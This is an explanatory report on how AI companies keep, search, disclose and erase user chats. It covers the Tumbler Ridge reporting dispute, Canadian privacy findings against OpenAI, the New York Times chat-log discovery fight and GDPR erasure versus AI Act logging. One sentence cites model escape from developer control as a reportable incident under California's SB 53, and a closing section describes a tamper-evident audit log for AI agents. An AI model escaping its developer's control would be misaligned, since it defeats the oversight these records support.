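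The exceptions also narrow once the danger has passed. British Columbia complains that OpenAI refused to give it the chats after the shooting. By then there was no attack left to prevent, and Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI's policy is to give law enforcement content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. If the Act covers chatbots, that refusal is easier to defend than OpenAI's decision not to tell the police in June 2025.

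### A finding against OpenAI for collecting too much

On 6 May 2026, between the shooting and the province's lawsuit, the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published the results of an investigation that began in 2023. They examined how OpenAI used personal information to develop and run ChatGPT, focusing on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out the findings.

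The offices accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far more data than it needed. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from the open web, including social media and discussion forums. These sites contain details of people's health problems and political views, information about children, and rumours that may be false.

OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan offices disagreed, because people who posted on a forum years ago could not have expected a company to train a language model on their words, and because sensitive information generally requires express consent. They also found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training models on users' chats, which human trainers might read.

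These three offices also found that OpenAI had not checked how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were, although it had tested accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history. All four offices found that OpenAI had released the models before it had a final policy on deleting personal information. It kept data from the web for "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, which sets no real limit.

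OpenAI disputed most of the findings but changed its practices. It had already retired both models and built a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also adopted formal retention schedules and promised to report quarterly until it met its remaining commitments.

The offices then reached different conclusions about OpenAI. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta held that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for data taken from the web. Quebec considered consent and retention unresolved. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa (2026) attributes much of the split to the wording of the laws, because those of British Columbia and Alberta do not recognise implied consent in the way PIPEDA does. She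 thinks the federal office stretched implied consent to cover what legitimate interest covers in Europe.

Within five months, OpenAI faced a finding that it had gathered too much personal data and a lawsuit from British Columbia alleging that it had done too little with the data it had. The two complaints are compatible because the commissioners objected mainly to data that OpenAI took from the open web to train models, while the lawsuit concerns the chats of one user whom staff had already investigated. OpenAI could have collected much less from the web and still called the police about that user. The commissioners did not examine misuse monitoring. They accepted that using chats to improve the models was proportionate, but not that users had validly consented.

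The findings still matter for anyone who wants companies to watch users more closely, because a Canadian company that keeps chats to look for dangerous users needs a stated purpose, a retention schedule and either consent or an exception to the consent requirement. PIPEDA's exceptions for telling the police don't cover how the company may collect and search everyone else's chats beforehand.

### One threat among a million users

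The lawsuit concerns one decision about one user. A reporting rule would be difficult because it would apply to everyone, and real threats are very rare.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT, and one in a million poses a real threat. That makes 1,200 dangerous users. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would find 1,080 dangerous users, miss 120, and flag about 1.2 million harmless ones.

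The chance that a flagged user is a real threat is

*p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. Here the result is about 0.09%, or one flagged user in 1,100. The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that its mistakes swamp its successes.

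A company could mistake a harmless user for a dangerous one. OpenAI points out in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence in ChatGPT because they are frightened or angry, writing fiction, or asking about history or the news.

Human review removes most false flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the real threats and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless users they see. The company could also raise the detector's threshold, so that it catches only 60% of real threats but wrongly flags just one harmless user in 100,000. The table gives the weekly results.

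| Method | Real threats reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% | 120 |
| Review every flag | 864 | 12,000 | 6.7% | 336 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 720 | 12,000 | 5.7% | 480 |
| Higher threshold and review | 576 | 120 | 83% | 624 |

With both measures, most reports are right, but the company misses more than half of the dangerous users. Compared with review alone, the higher threshold spares 11,880 harmless people a report to the police each week but misses another 288 real threats. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report and how much harm a mistaken visit causes.

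The higher threshold also requires far fewer reviewers. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 1.2 million flags takes about 5,000 full-time staff, compared with about 53 under the higher threshold.

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. A case that misleads software, such as a realistic short story, may also mislead a reviewer, so the two checks won't be fully independent. Mass killers are also surely rarer than one user in a million. At one in 100 million, even the strictest method in the table would report about six real threats and 120 harmless people.

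The example is a good argument against sending every flag to the police, but a weaker defence of OpenAI in this case. Van Rootselaar's account had already gone through the detector and a human review. If the province's allegation is true, the reviewers had also picked it out for referral, which would put it in the small group of cases where a report is most likely to be right.

### A duty to warn

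People who want to require AI companies to report dangerous users often cite therapists' duty to protect potential victims, which arose from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

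Canada's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. Lawyer-client privilege covered the conversation, but the court allowed disclosure because there was a clear and imminent danger of death or serious injury to an identifiable group. It did not create a general duty to report. OpenAI's 2025 standard resembles the court's test for disclosure. The students of one school might count as an identifiable group under the Canadian test, but California's narrower rule might not protect them unless the user had singled somebody out.

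One argument for extending the duty to AI companies is that a chatbot provider, like a therapist, may have the only warning of an attack. At present, each company sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police and can change it without telling anyone. OpenAI says it would now report the account it decided not to report in 2025, which suggests its earlier threshold was too high. A legal duty would make the threshold public and apply it to OpenAI's competitors too. It could also protect companies that report in good faith, so that fear of a privacy claim doesn't stop them from reporting.

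The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has professional training, usually knows the patient, and can ask another question before deciding. A reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger who may be joking or writing a novel. The "should know" part of *Tarasoff* would be especially hard to apply. After an attack, the flag that mattered would look obvious to a jury, even if it had been one among 1.2 million that week. Companies would protect themselves by reporting far more people, and the police would have to work out which reports were serious.

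A duty to report could also drive away the people it is meant to reach, since users have more reason to hold back if the police might visit them than if their chats are only stored. Therapists have made the same objection to *Tarasoff* since the 1970s.

The evidence that British Columbia is using could also discourage companies from reviewing users' chats. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, stressed that the chats were alarming enough to trigger an internal review. A company that never looked at the account could not be accused of ignoring its own reviewers. Liability that depends on what staff knew can therefore make it safer for a company to know less about misuse, as can a duty to report only the misuse it finds.

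A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only when a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious, near-term danger, and it could protect good-faith decisions whether or not the company reports the user. This duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account if the allegation about the reviewers is true, without making a company liable for every flag it misjudged. It would still reward companies that employ no reviewers unless lawmakers also required some monitoring, which would bring back the constitutional problem that de Mello Barreto raises for the United States.

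Geist would rather have more transparency than more reporting to the police. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it will keep examining how open it is about its referrals. If OpenAI published how many users it flags, how many it reports and how many reports prove justified, lawmakers could replace the assumed rates in the table with real ones. But transparency alone would not have alerted the police to Van Rootselaar, so it works better as a first step towards a reporting rule than as a substitute for one.

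Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has not ruled out such a rule. In a speech Global News reported in March 2026, he said that Canada can protect people from imminent harm while respecting privacy if the law includes "appropriate thresholds". The Logic reported that in February federal ministers had threatened to legislate through two planned bills, on privacy and online harms, if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols quickly. In May Scassa was still asking why the government had not reintroduced its privacy reform.

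California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes close to a duty to warn, but it does not cover a user who talks about shooting people at a school. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping its developer's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

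## The copyright lawsuit that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

For more than four months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The court order covered even chats that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to erase. The lawsuit later exposed the tools OpenAI had built to check whether its models copy their training data.

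### Why the publishers wanted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers followed, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as they call themselves in court, want to know how much of their journalism OpenAI copied to train its models, and how often ChatGPT reproduces passages of it word for word or nearly so ("regurgitates" it). They can answer the first question from the training data, but to answer the second they need ChatGPT's responses to its users.

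The Times attached examples of regurgitation to its complaint. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to force these results and that people don't use ChatGPT this way. OpenAI had already called regurgitation "a rare bug". Both responses are claims about ordinary use, and chat logs are the best record of it.

The publishers also wanted to study retrieval, in which ChatGPT fetches articles from the web while it answers. According to a filing quoted in *OpenAI slams court order*, their experts also needed to see how real users interact with the product and how often it makes things up. Evidence that many people read the news through ChatGPT instead of on the publishers' sites would help show harm to the market for the original articles, which counts against fair use.

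### The order to keep everything

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws "throughout the country and the world".

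Four months later, on 13 May 2025, she changed her mind. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. She issued it because OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep any of this data without an order, and because the publishers' new figures suggested that the volume of deleted chats was significant. The two-page order does not analyse any particular privacy law.

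OpenAI called the order vastly overbroad and appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge, who affirmed it on 26 June. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reported that Stein found OpenAI had not met the high bar for overturning a magistrate's decision. He also thought the challenge might be premature because the two sides were working on a solution.

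The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to hold any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it kept storing a limited set of other users' April to September data. The set probably begins in April because OpenAI's 30-day deletion period meant that in mid-May it still had some chats that users had deleted in April.

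OpenAI could use the stored chats only to meet its legal obligations, so although it held months of deleted conversations, its safety staff could not search them for dangerous users.

### A European user's deleted chat

Suppose a woman in Berlin deleted a chat about her divorce on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but the court order required the company to keep it. She then used her right to erasure under the GDPR.

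OpenAI could not argue that the law required it to keep the chat, because an American court order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. It could have relied on the exception for data necessary for legal claims, but a chat about a divorce is very unlikely to contain a Times article, so it is hard to call that chat necessary. OpenAI's best reply would have been that nobody could tell which chats mattered without searching them all. A regulator might accept that for a few months, though probably not indefinitely. If OpenAI refused her request, it had to explain why within a month and tell her she could complain to a regulator.

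Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a non-EU court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American court order alone therefore doesn't justify sending data abroad, but the GDPR still allows transfers on other grounds, including when they are necessary for legal claims. Because Article 48 concerns transfer and disclosure, it matters more when a company hands chats over than when it only has to keep them.

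American courts do not treat such foreign rules as binding. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although judges should consider the other country's interests. A company that operates in both places can therefore face conflicting legal obligations.

OpenAI was careful in public about whether the order violated the GDPR. On its web page about the order, it answers that question only by saying that it must follow the law and that the Times' demand "does not align with our privacy standards". If OpenAI had told its European users that the order broke the GDPR, it would have been admitting that it was breaking the law by complying.

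The laws conflicted directly over European chats that no exception covered. The conflict ended when OpenAI became free to delete those chats, and Judges Wang and Stein never had to decide which law should prevail.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers wanted to read the chats as well as have them preserved. According to OpenAI, they asked for 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. In July they asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted that offer but kept the right to ask for more.

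OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but the publishers refused. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) described a method based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, software might split each article into overlapping runs of eight words and pick out any chat that contains one of them. This catches verbatim copying well, but it can miss a close paraphrase or an invented quotation attributed to the Times.

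On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. Her main reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), was that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when the chats were anonymised and a protective order restricted who could see them.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it said that courts do not let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Google does not write its users' emails. ChatGPT wrote the replies in every conversation, and the publishers expect to find their articles in those replies. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang refused OpenAI's request on 2 December, again finding that it had not shown a risk to its users, according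 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case, and that Wang had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but then minimised them. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, given the sample's size, the removal of personal details and the protective order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

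OpenAI had also cited a wiretap case. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had intercepted, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order "the least burdensome discovery possible". Under the GDPR's necessity test, though, the existence of a less intrusive method would have been one of OpenAI's best arguments.

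Under Stein's reasoning, users have less privacy in chats that a company routinely keeps, so a company that keeps more chats to monitor for misuse also makes more of them available to anyone who sues it. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if AI companies "really cared about privacy", they would not collect all this data.

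In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt chats on users' own devices so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse might reach a small team of human reviewers. The encryption would leave much less data that a court could order OpenAI to produce or that an investigator could examine after an accident.

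### How well the safeguards worked

| Safeguard | What it did | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Cut the number of chats from 1.4 billion to 20 million | The people in the sample got no extra protection from it |
| De-identification | Masked names, passwords and other private details | A person's story can identify them without a name |
| Protective order | Let only the publishers' outside lawyers and their consultants see the chats | It depends on those people obeying it |
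| Segregated storage | Let only a small, audited OpenAI team open the preserved chats | An intruder could still steal them |
| Exempted customers | Left out ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and customers with zero data retention | Ordinary users could not opt out |

OpenAI lists businesses, universities and API users as customers whose chats are excluded from the sample of 20 million, but it does not list Europeans. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it may include European chats, even though the later duty to preserve chats no longer covers them. OpenAI needed a lawful ground under the GDPR to disclose those chats unless the masking made them truly anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply.

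Masking was also hard to do without spoiling the evidence, because a tool that masks every name will also mask the byline on a copied article. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about five weeks before the end of fact discovery, the stage when each side collects evidence from the other. The publishers complain that even this version hides some of their own names and web domains.

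Whether 20 million chats are enough depends on what the publishers want to measure. Suppose ChatGPT copies a publisher's text in one chat per million. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such chats, give or take 4 or 5, which is enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. If the experts found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 6.7 million (3 ÷ 20 million). But according to The Decoder, the publishers also wanted to show how the problem changed over 23 months. Twenty cases would average fewer than one a month, while a sample of 120 million chats would give about five a month.

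The sample also cannot include conversations that OpenAI erased before it was drawn, and people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls have more reason than most to delete their chats. The publishers say that OpenAI then deleted over a million of the 20 million selected chats, about 5%, before delivering the sample, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402, less than 4%, because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, which looks slightly too high, since these figures add up to about 9%.

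Even large differences between the missing chats and the rest would distort the result only moderately. If the missing 5% contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be 0.95 + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45 times the measured one.

### The tools OpenAI had already built

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. Their motion centres on Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort to find and reduce memorisation, in which a model stores passages of its training data and can repeat them. Much of the motion is blacked out, and it gives only the publishers' side.

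By that account, OpenAI started the work in May 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. Its staff built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles and to strip personal details from chats. By June 2023 they had about 78 million de-identified conversations for testing. After the Times sued, OpenAI also created a filter that could block copied text. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) describes it as a Bloom filter, a compact index that quickly shows whether a phrase is probably on a list, and reports that it also logged its matches.

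The publishers contrast this with what OpenAI told the court. In September 2024 its lawyers said it did not have tools to search the training data efficiently. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vinnie Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say his April 2026 testimony contradicted this.

Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. Monaco's declaration was about searching the full archive, and a tool that works on 78 million prepared chats might not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. The publishers dismiss such distinctions as "semantic gamesmanship". OpenAI also said in May 2026 that the 78 million chats had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025. If so, it was not really hiding them, but it is odd that it then spent months opposing a request to produce them.

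The publishers argue that OpenAI should have stopped deleting chats as soon as the Times sued. But Wang refused to order blanket preservation in January 2025, which weakens their complaint about deletions before her May 2025 order. The deletions after that order are harder to defend.

OpenAI rejects the whole motion. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. In its formal reply in August, OpenAI said the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument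 that the motion relies on routine practices and mischaracterises events.

Wang had already criticised OpenAI on a narrower issue, the objections during Monaco's first session of testimony in January 2026. She found that they had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and she ordered a second session. Currier quotes a news report that Wang postponed a decision on sanctions until she had seen how the second session went. The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion by early December 2026.

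### Do lawsuits discourage memorisation tests?

Developers have good reasons besides copyright to test for memorisation, since a model that can repeat a newspaper article can also repeat somebody's phone number. The tests need search tools, realistic chats and records of the results, and a plaintiff can ask for all of these.

The publishers are using Project Giraffe as evidence of copying. They also argue that it shows OpenAI could have searched its logs before deleting them, and that OpenAI therefore deleted them in bad faith. A company that had never built such tools could truthfully have said it couldn't search its logs. Having the tools makes a company easier to sue, which discourages companies from building them.

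Companies also have an incentive to keep records, because courts can punish them if records are missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the court can also tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party.

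The publishers want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their work, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. That could hurt OpenAI more than a bad test result, because a test that found copying in one chat per million, for example, would at least support the claim that regurgitation is rare.

But Rule 37(e) applies only to information that already exists, and only once the company can expect a lawsuit. It gives a company a strong reason to keep its test results but no reason to run the test. Large AI developers can now almost always expect copyright suits, so the only safe option left for a company that wants no record of a bad result is not to run the test.

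OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The publishers say OpenAI ran tests in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times complained about the use of its articles, and more in 2024, after the Times sued. The threat of liability may have led to more testing. But one company's record can't show what other companies decided not to build.

Lawsuits may have more effect on who sees the test results. OpenAI's list of documents it withheld as legally privileged includes one "prepared at the direction of" its outside lawyers. The court also denied, for the time being, the publishers' request for evaluations OpenAI made after the lawsuit began. A company can therefore protect some tests by running them through its lawyers, but then has a reason not to share the results with regulators or outside researchers.

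Existing law offers a little more protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was at fault. OpenAI might invoke this rule for the filter it built after the Times sued. The rule would be much less useful for Giraffe's earlier tests. It also limits only what a jury may hear, so a company would still have to hand over the evidence if required.

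### The case in December 2026

The court dismissed some of the Times' claims in August 2026, and in September OpenAI filed its arguments for a decision without a trial. In early November the publishers, who say OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

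The US government has filed a brief supporting fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks training the models was likely fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. The 78 million chats contain no examples of fetching, so for evidence of it the publishers depend mainly on the 20 million that OpenAI tried to withhold.

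## Erasing personal data while keeping an audit trail

The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats came from a judge in one lawsuit and lasted a few months, but EU law will soon create a similar problem permanently. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased, while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to keep records of what their high-risk systems do. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and software used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

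### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

Under the Act, the provider develops a system and the deployer uses it. If an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The periods below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

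| Article | Who | Duty | Period | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | "over the lifetime of the system" | Often |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | "at least six months" | Often |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | "at least six months" | Often |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality procedures and certificates | "10 years after" the system goes on the market | Rarely |

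Article 12 requires a system to be able to log events for as long as it operates, but the company does not have to keep every log entry that long.

The AI Act's ten-year rule hardly affects erasure, because the documents it covers describe how the provider designed, tested and certified the system. They may name an engineer, but they seldom contain anything about the people the system has assessed. An employer would be wrong to cite the rule as a reason for refusing to delete a CV.

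Logs are more likely to contain personal data, though how much depends on the company. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record. For most systems, Article 12 lists only purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after its release. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match (which may be a photograph of somebody's face), and who verified the result.

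Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Until standards exist, companies can use non-binding advice such as the record-keeping guide from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

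### How far the erasure exceptions go

Each law makes its rule depend on the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless a different rule is set in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, does not apply where EU or national law requires a company to keep the data.

The most sensible reading is that the exception overrides erasure requests for the first six months. If every request overrode the six-month minimum, anyone could remove an entry that an investigator needed, and the minimum would achieve very little. But the exception covers only data that the company needs to comply. The Act doesn't list the fields, so the company has to justify each one.

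The EDPB takes this view of a similar duty, the requirement in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) that online platforms protect children. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the duty can justify using personal data if the platform shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, but it does not justify storing a user's age permanently.

The legal-claims exception suits decisions that people often challenge, such as rejections for jobs and loans, and it can justify keeping records beyond the six months. It works less well for a system whose decisions nobody has disputed, because if a hypothetical lawsuit were enough, the exception would cover almost any record.

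The exception for scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest applies only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's record rarely does that, but many deletions together can. Suppose software shortlists 500 of 5,000 men (10%) and 400 of 5,000 women (8%). If 1,000 of the rejected women then have their records erased, the log shows 400 women shortlisted out of 4,000, which is also 10%, and no longer shows the gap. The company can avoid this by adding each decision to running totals before it erases any records. These totals do not identify anybody when the groups are this large.

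### Records outside the minimum

The exceptions leave several gaps, one of which concerns logs that a company keeps for longer than six months. The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months, so a bank could argue that the appropriate period for a 20-year mortgage is several years. The legal-obligation exception would then cover that whole period, but if the bank's interpretation is wrong, it has been refusing valid erasure requests. Standards or official guidance could resolve this legal uncertainty.

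The AI Act does not help a company justify safety records it keeps voluntarily. A chatbot company that keeps flagged chats usually relies on its legitimate interest, so it may have to justify keeping them if a user objects. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) analysed 205 decisions on erasure that regulators made in the GDPR's first five years. In the most useful precedent, a regulator allowed Spotify to keep the credit card details of people who had used a free trial, to stop them from getting another. A company that bans a user for seeking weapons advice has a stronger reason to keep an identifier, but the precedent gives much less support for keeping the chats.

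General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also outside the six-month rule unless somebody uses them in a high-risk system. Their developers must separately document the models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also track serious incidents. Neither duty sets a minimum period for keeping users' chats.

Companies unsure whether to delete personal data have had good reason to do so. Sun and colleagues found 78 cases in which organisations mishandled the exceptions, but none in which a regulator penalised an organisation for granting a request it should have refused. They therefore advise companies to grant a request unless an exception obviously applies. This advice is sensible for avoiding GDPR fines, but a company that follows it will lose records that might later explain an accident. From December 2027, deleting a required log too early could also breach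 the AI Act.

The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on the two laws. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* in June 2026 that the final version could arrive by the end of the year. An EDPB lawyer said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. The lawyer did not list erasure from logs, which *EU Digital Laws*, published by the privacy association IAPP, had identified as a problem in April 2026.

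### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer's software screens a woman's application on 1 February 2028 and the employer rejects her. On 1 May she asks the employer to erase her data. The six-month minimum runs until 1 August. Suppose national law also gives her until then to sue for discrimination. The employer could reasonably handle her data as follows.

| Data | What to do on 1 May | Why |
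|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number | Remove from the log and lock in a separate file until 1 August | The employer needs them only to match a lawsuit to the log |
| CV and covering letter | Lock until 1 August | They are evidence if she sues |
| Facts the software took from the CV | Keep under a code until 1 August | They show what the score was based on |
| Score and rejection | Keep under the same code until 1 August | The log exists to record this event |
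| Time, software version and settings | Keep | They mainly describe the system |
| Name of the recruiter who checked the result | Replace with a staff code | An investigator needs to know whether a person checked |
| Entry in a pool of candidates for future jobs | Delete | No exception applies |
| Copy set aside to train the next version | Delete | The AI Act does not require it |
| The erasure request | Keep the date, a reference number and the outcome | The employer may have to prove that it responded |

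The CV is the hardest item because only it would reveal that the software had misread, say, her ten years of experience as one. Outside biometric identification, the Act does not clearly require a company to log the original input, so the employer has to rely mainly on the exception for legal claims to keep it. If she has not sued by 1 August, the employer should delete the locked files unless it can justify keeping them longer. The same applies to the coded facts, because a list of her qualifications and past employers could identify her even without a name.

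If the screening had taken place before December 2027, the AI Act would have given the employer no reason to keep anything, so the employer would have had to rely on the legal-claims exception to keep the score as well.

The employer also has to explain to her what it is keeping and why. Sun and colleagues describe cases in which regulators agreed that Google and Spotify could refuse a request but fined them for explaining the refusal badly. If the software company holds the logs, the employer needs a way to have it delete entries. The Danish regulator criticised a municipality whose supplier could not delete data on demand.

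The applicant would be wise to ask for a copy of her data before she asks the employer to erase it. Once the employer erases the score, she can no longer see it, correct it or use it to show discrimination.

### Codes, hashes and keys

The simplest way to keep a log without names is to use two tables. The log identifies each person by a code, such as 48213, and a second table records who has that code. To erase a person's identity, the company deletes their row from the second table.

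This fails if the remaining data can identify the person. In 2019 the Danish regulator acted against a taxi company that had "anonymised" nine million rides but kept enough other information to reconstruct the records. It also fails if the code is itself personal data, so codes should be random. Sun and colleagues found companies that had linked their tables by phone number or email address and then could not remove these without breaking the database. Regulators rejected this excuse and told the companies to redesign their systems.

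Some companies replace names or phone numbers with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, such as 64 characters. Nobody can run the function backwards, but the same input always gives the same output, so anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Danish phone numbers have eight digits, so there are at most 100 million of them, and a computer that tries a million a second will get through them all in 100 seconds. Adding random text to each number before hashing prevents an attacker from computing the hashes in advance, but if the log stores that text next to the hash, the attacker can still try every number. Including a secret key in the hash, and storing the key elsewhere, prevents this for as long as the key stays secret.

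A more thorough method is cryptographic erasure. The company encrypts the personal data and destroys the key when it has to erase the data. Backup copies become unreadable too, as long as nobody backed up the key.

An audit trail designed to reveal tampering often forms a chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits or deletes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Lawfully erasing personal data breaks the chain in the same way as deleting an entry to cover something up.

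Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log for AI agents that could avoid this. It works in four steps.

1. The recorder stores the content of each action, such as a command and its result, in encrypted form outside the chain.
2. It puts a short record in the chain, with the time, the name of the tool and a hash of the content.
3. It combines every 100 records into a single 32-byte hash and publishes this on a blockchain, so that the operator cannot quietly rewrite the log later.
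4. An auditor who needs to see three actions gets the keys to those three and can check their content against the hashes.

If the operator destroys a key, the content becomes unreadable but the chain stays intact.

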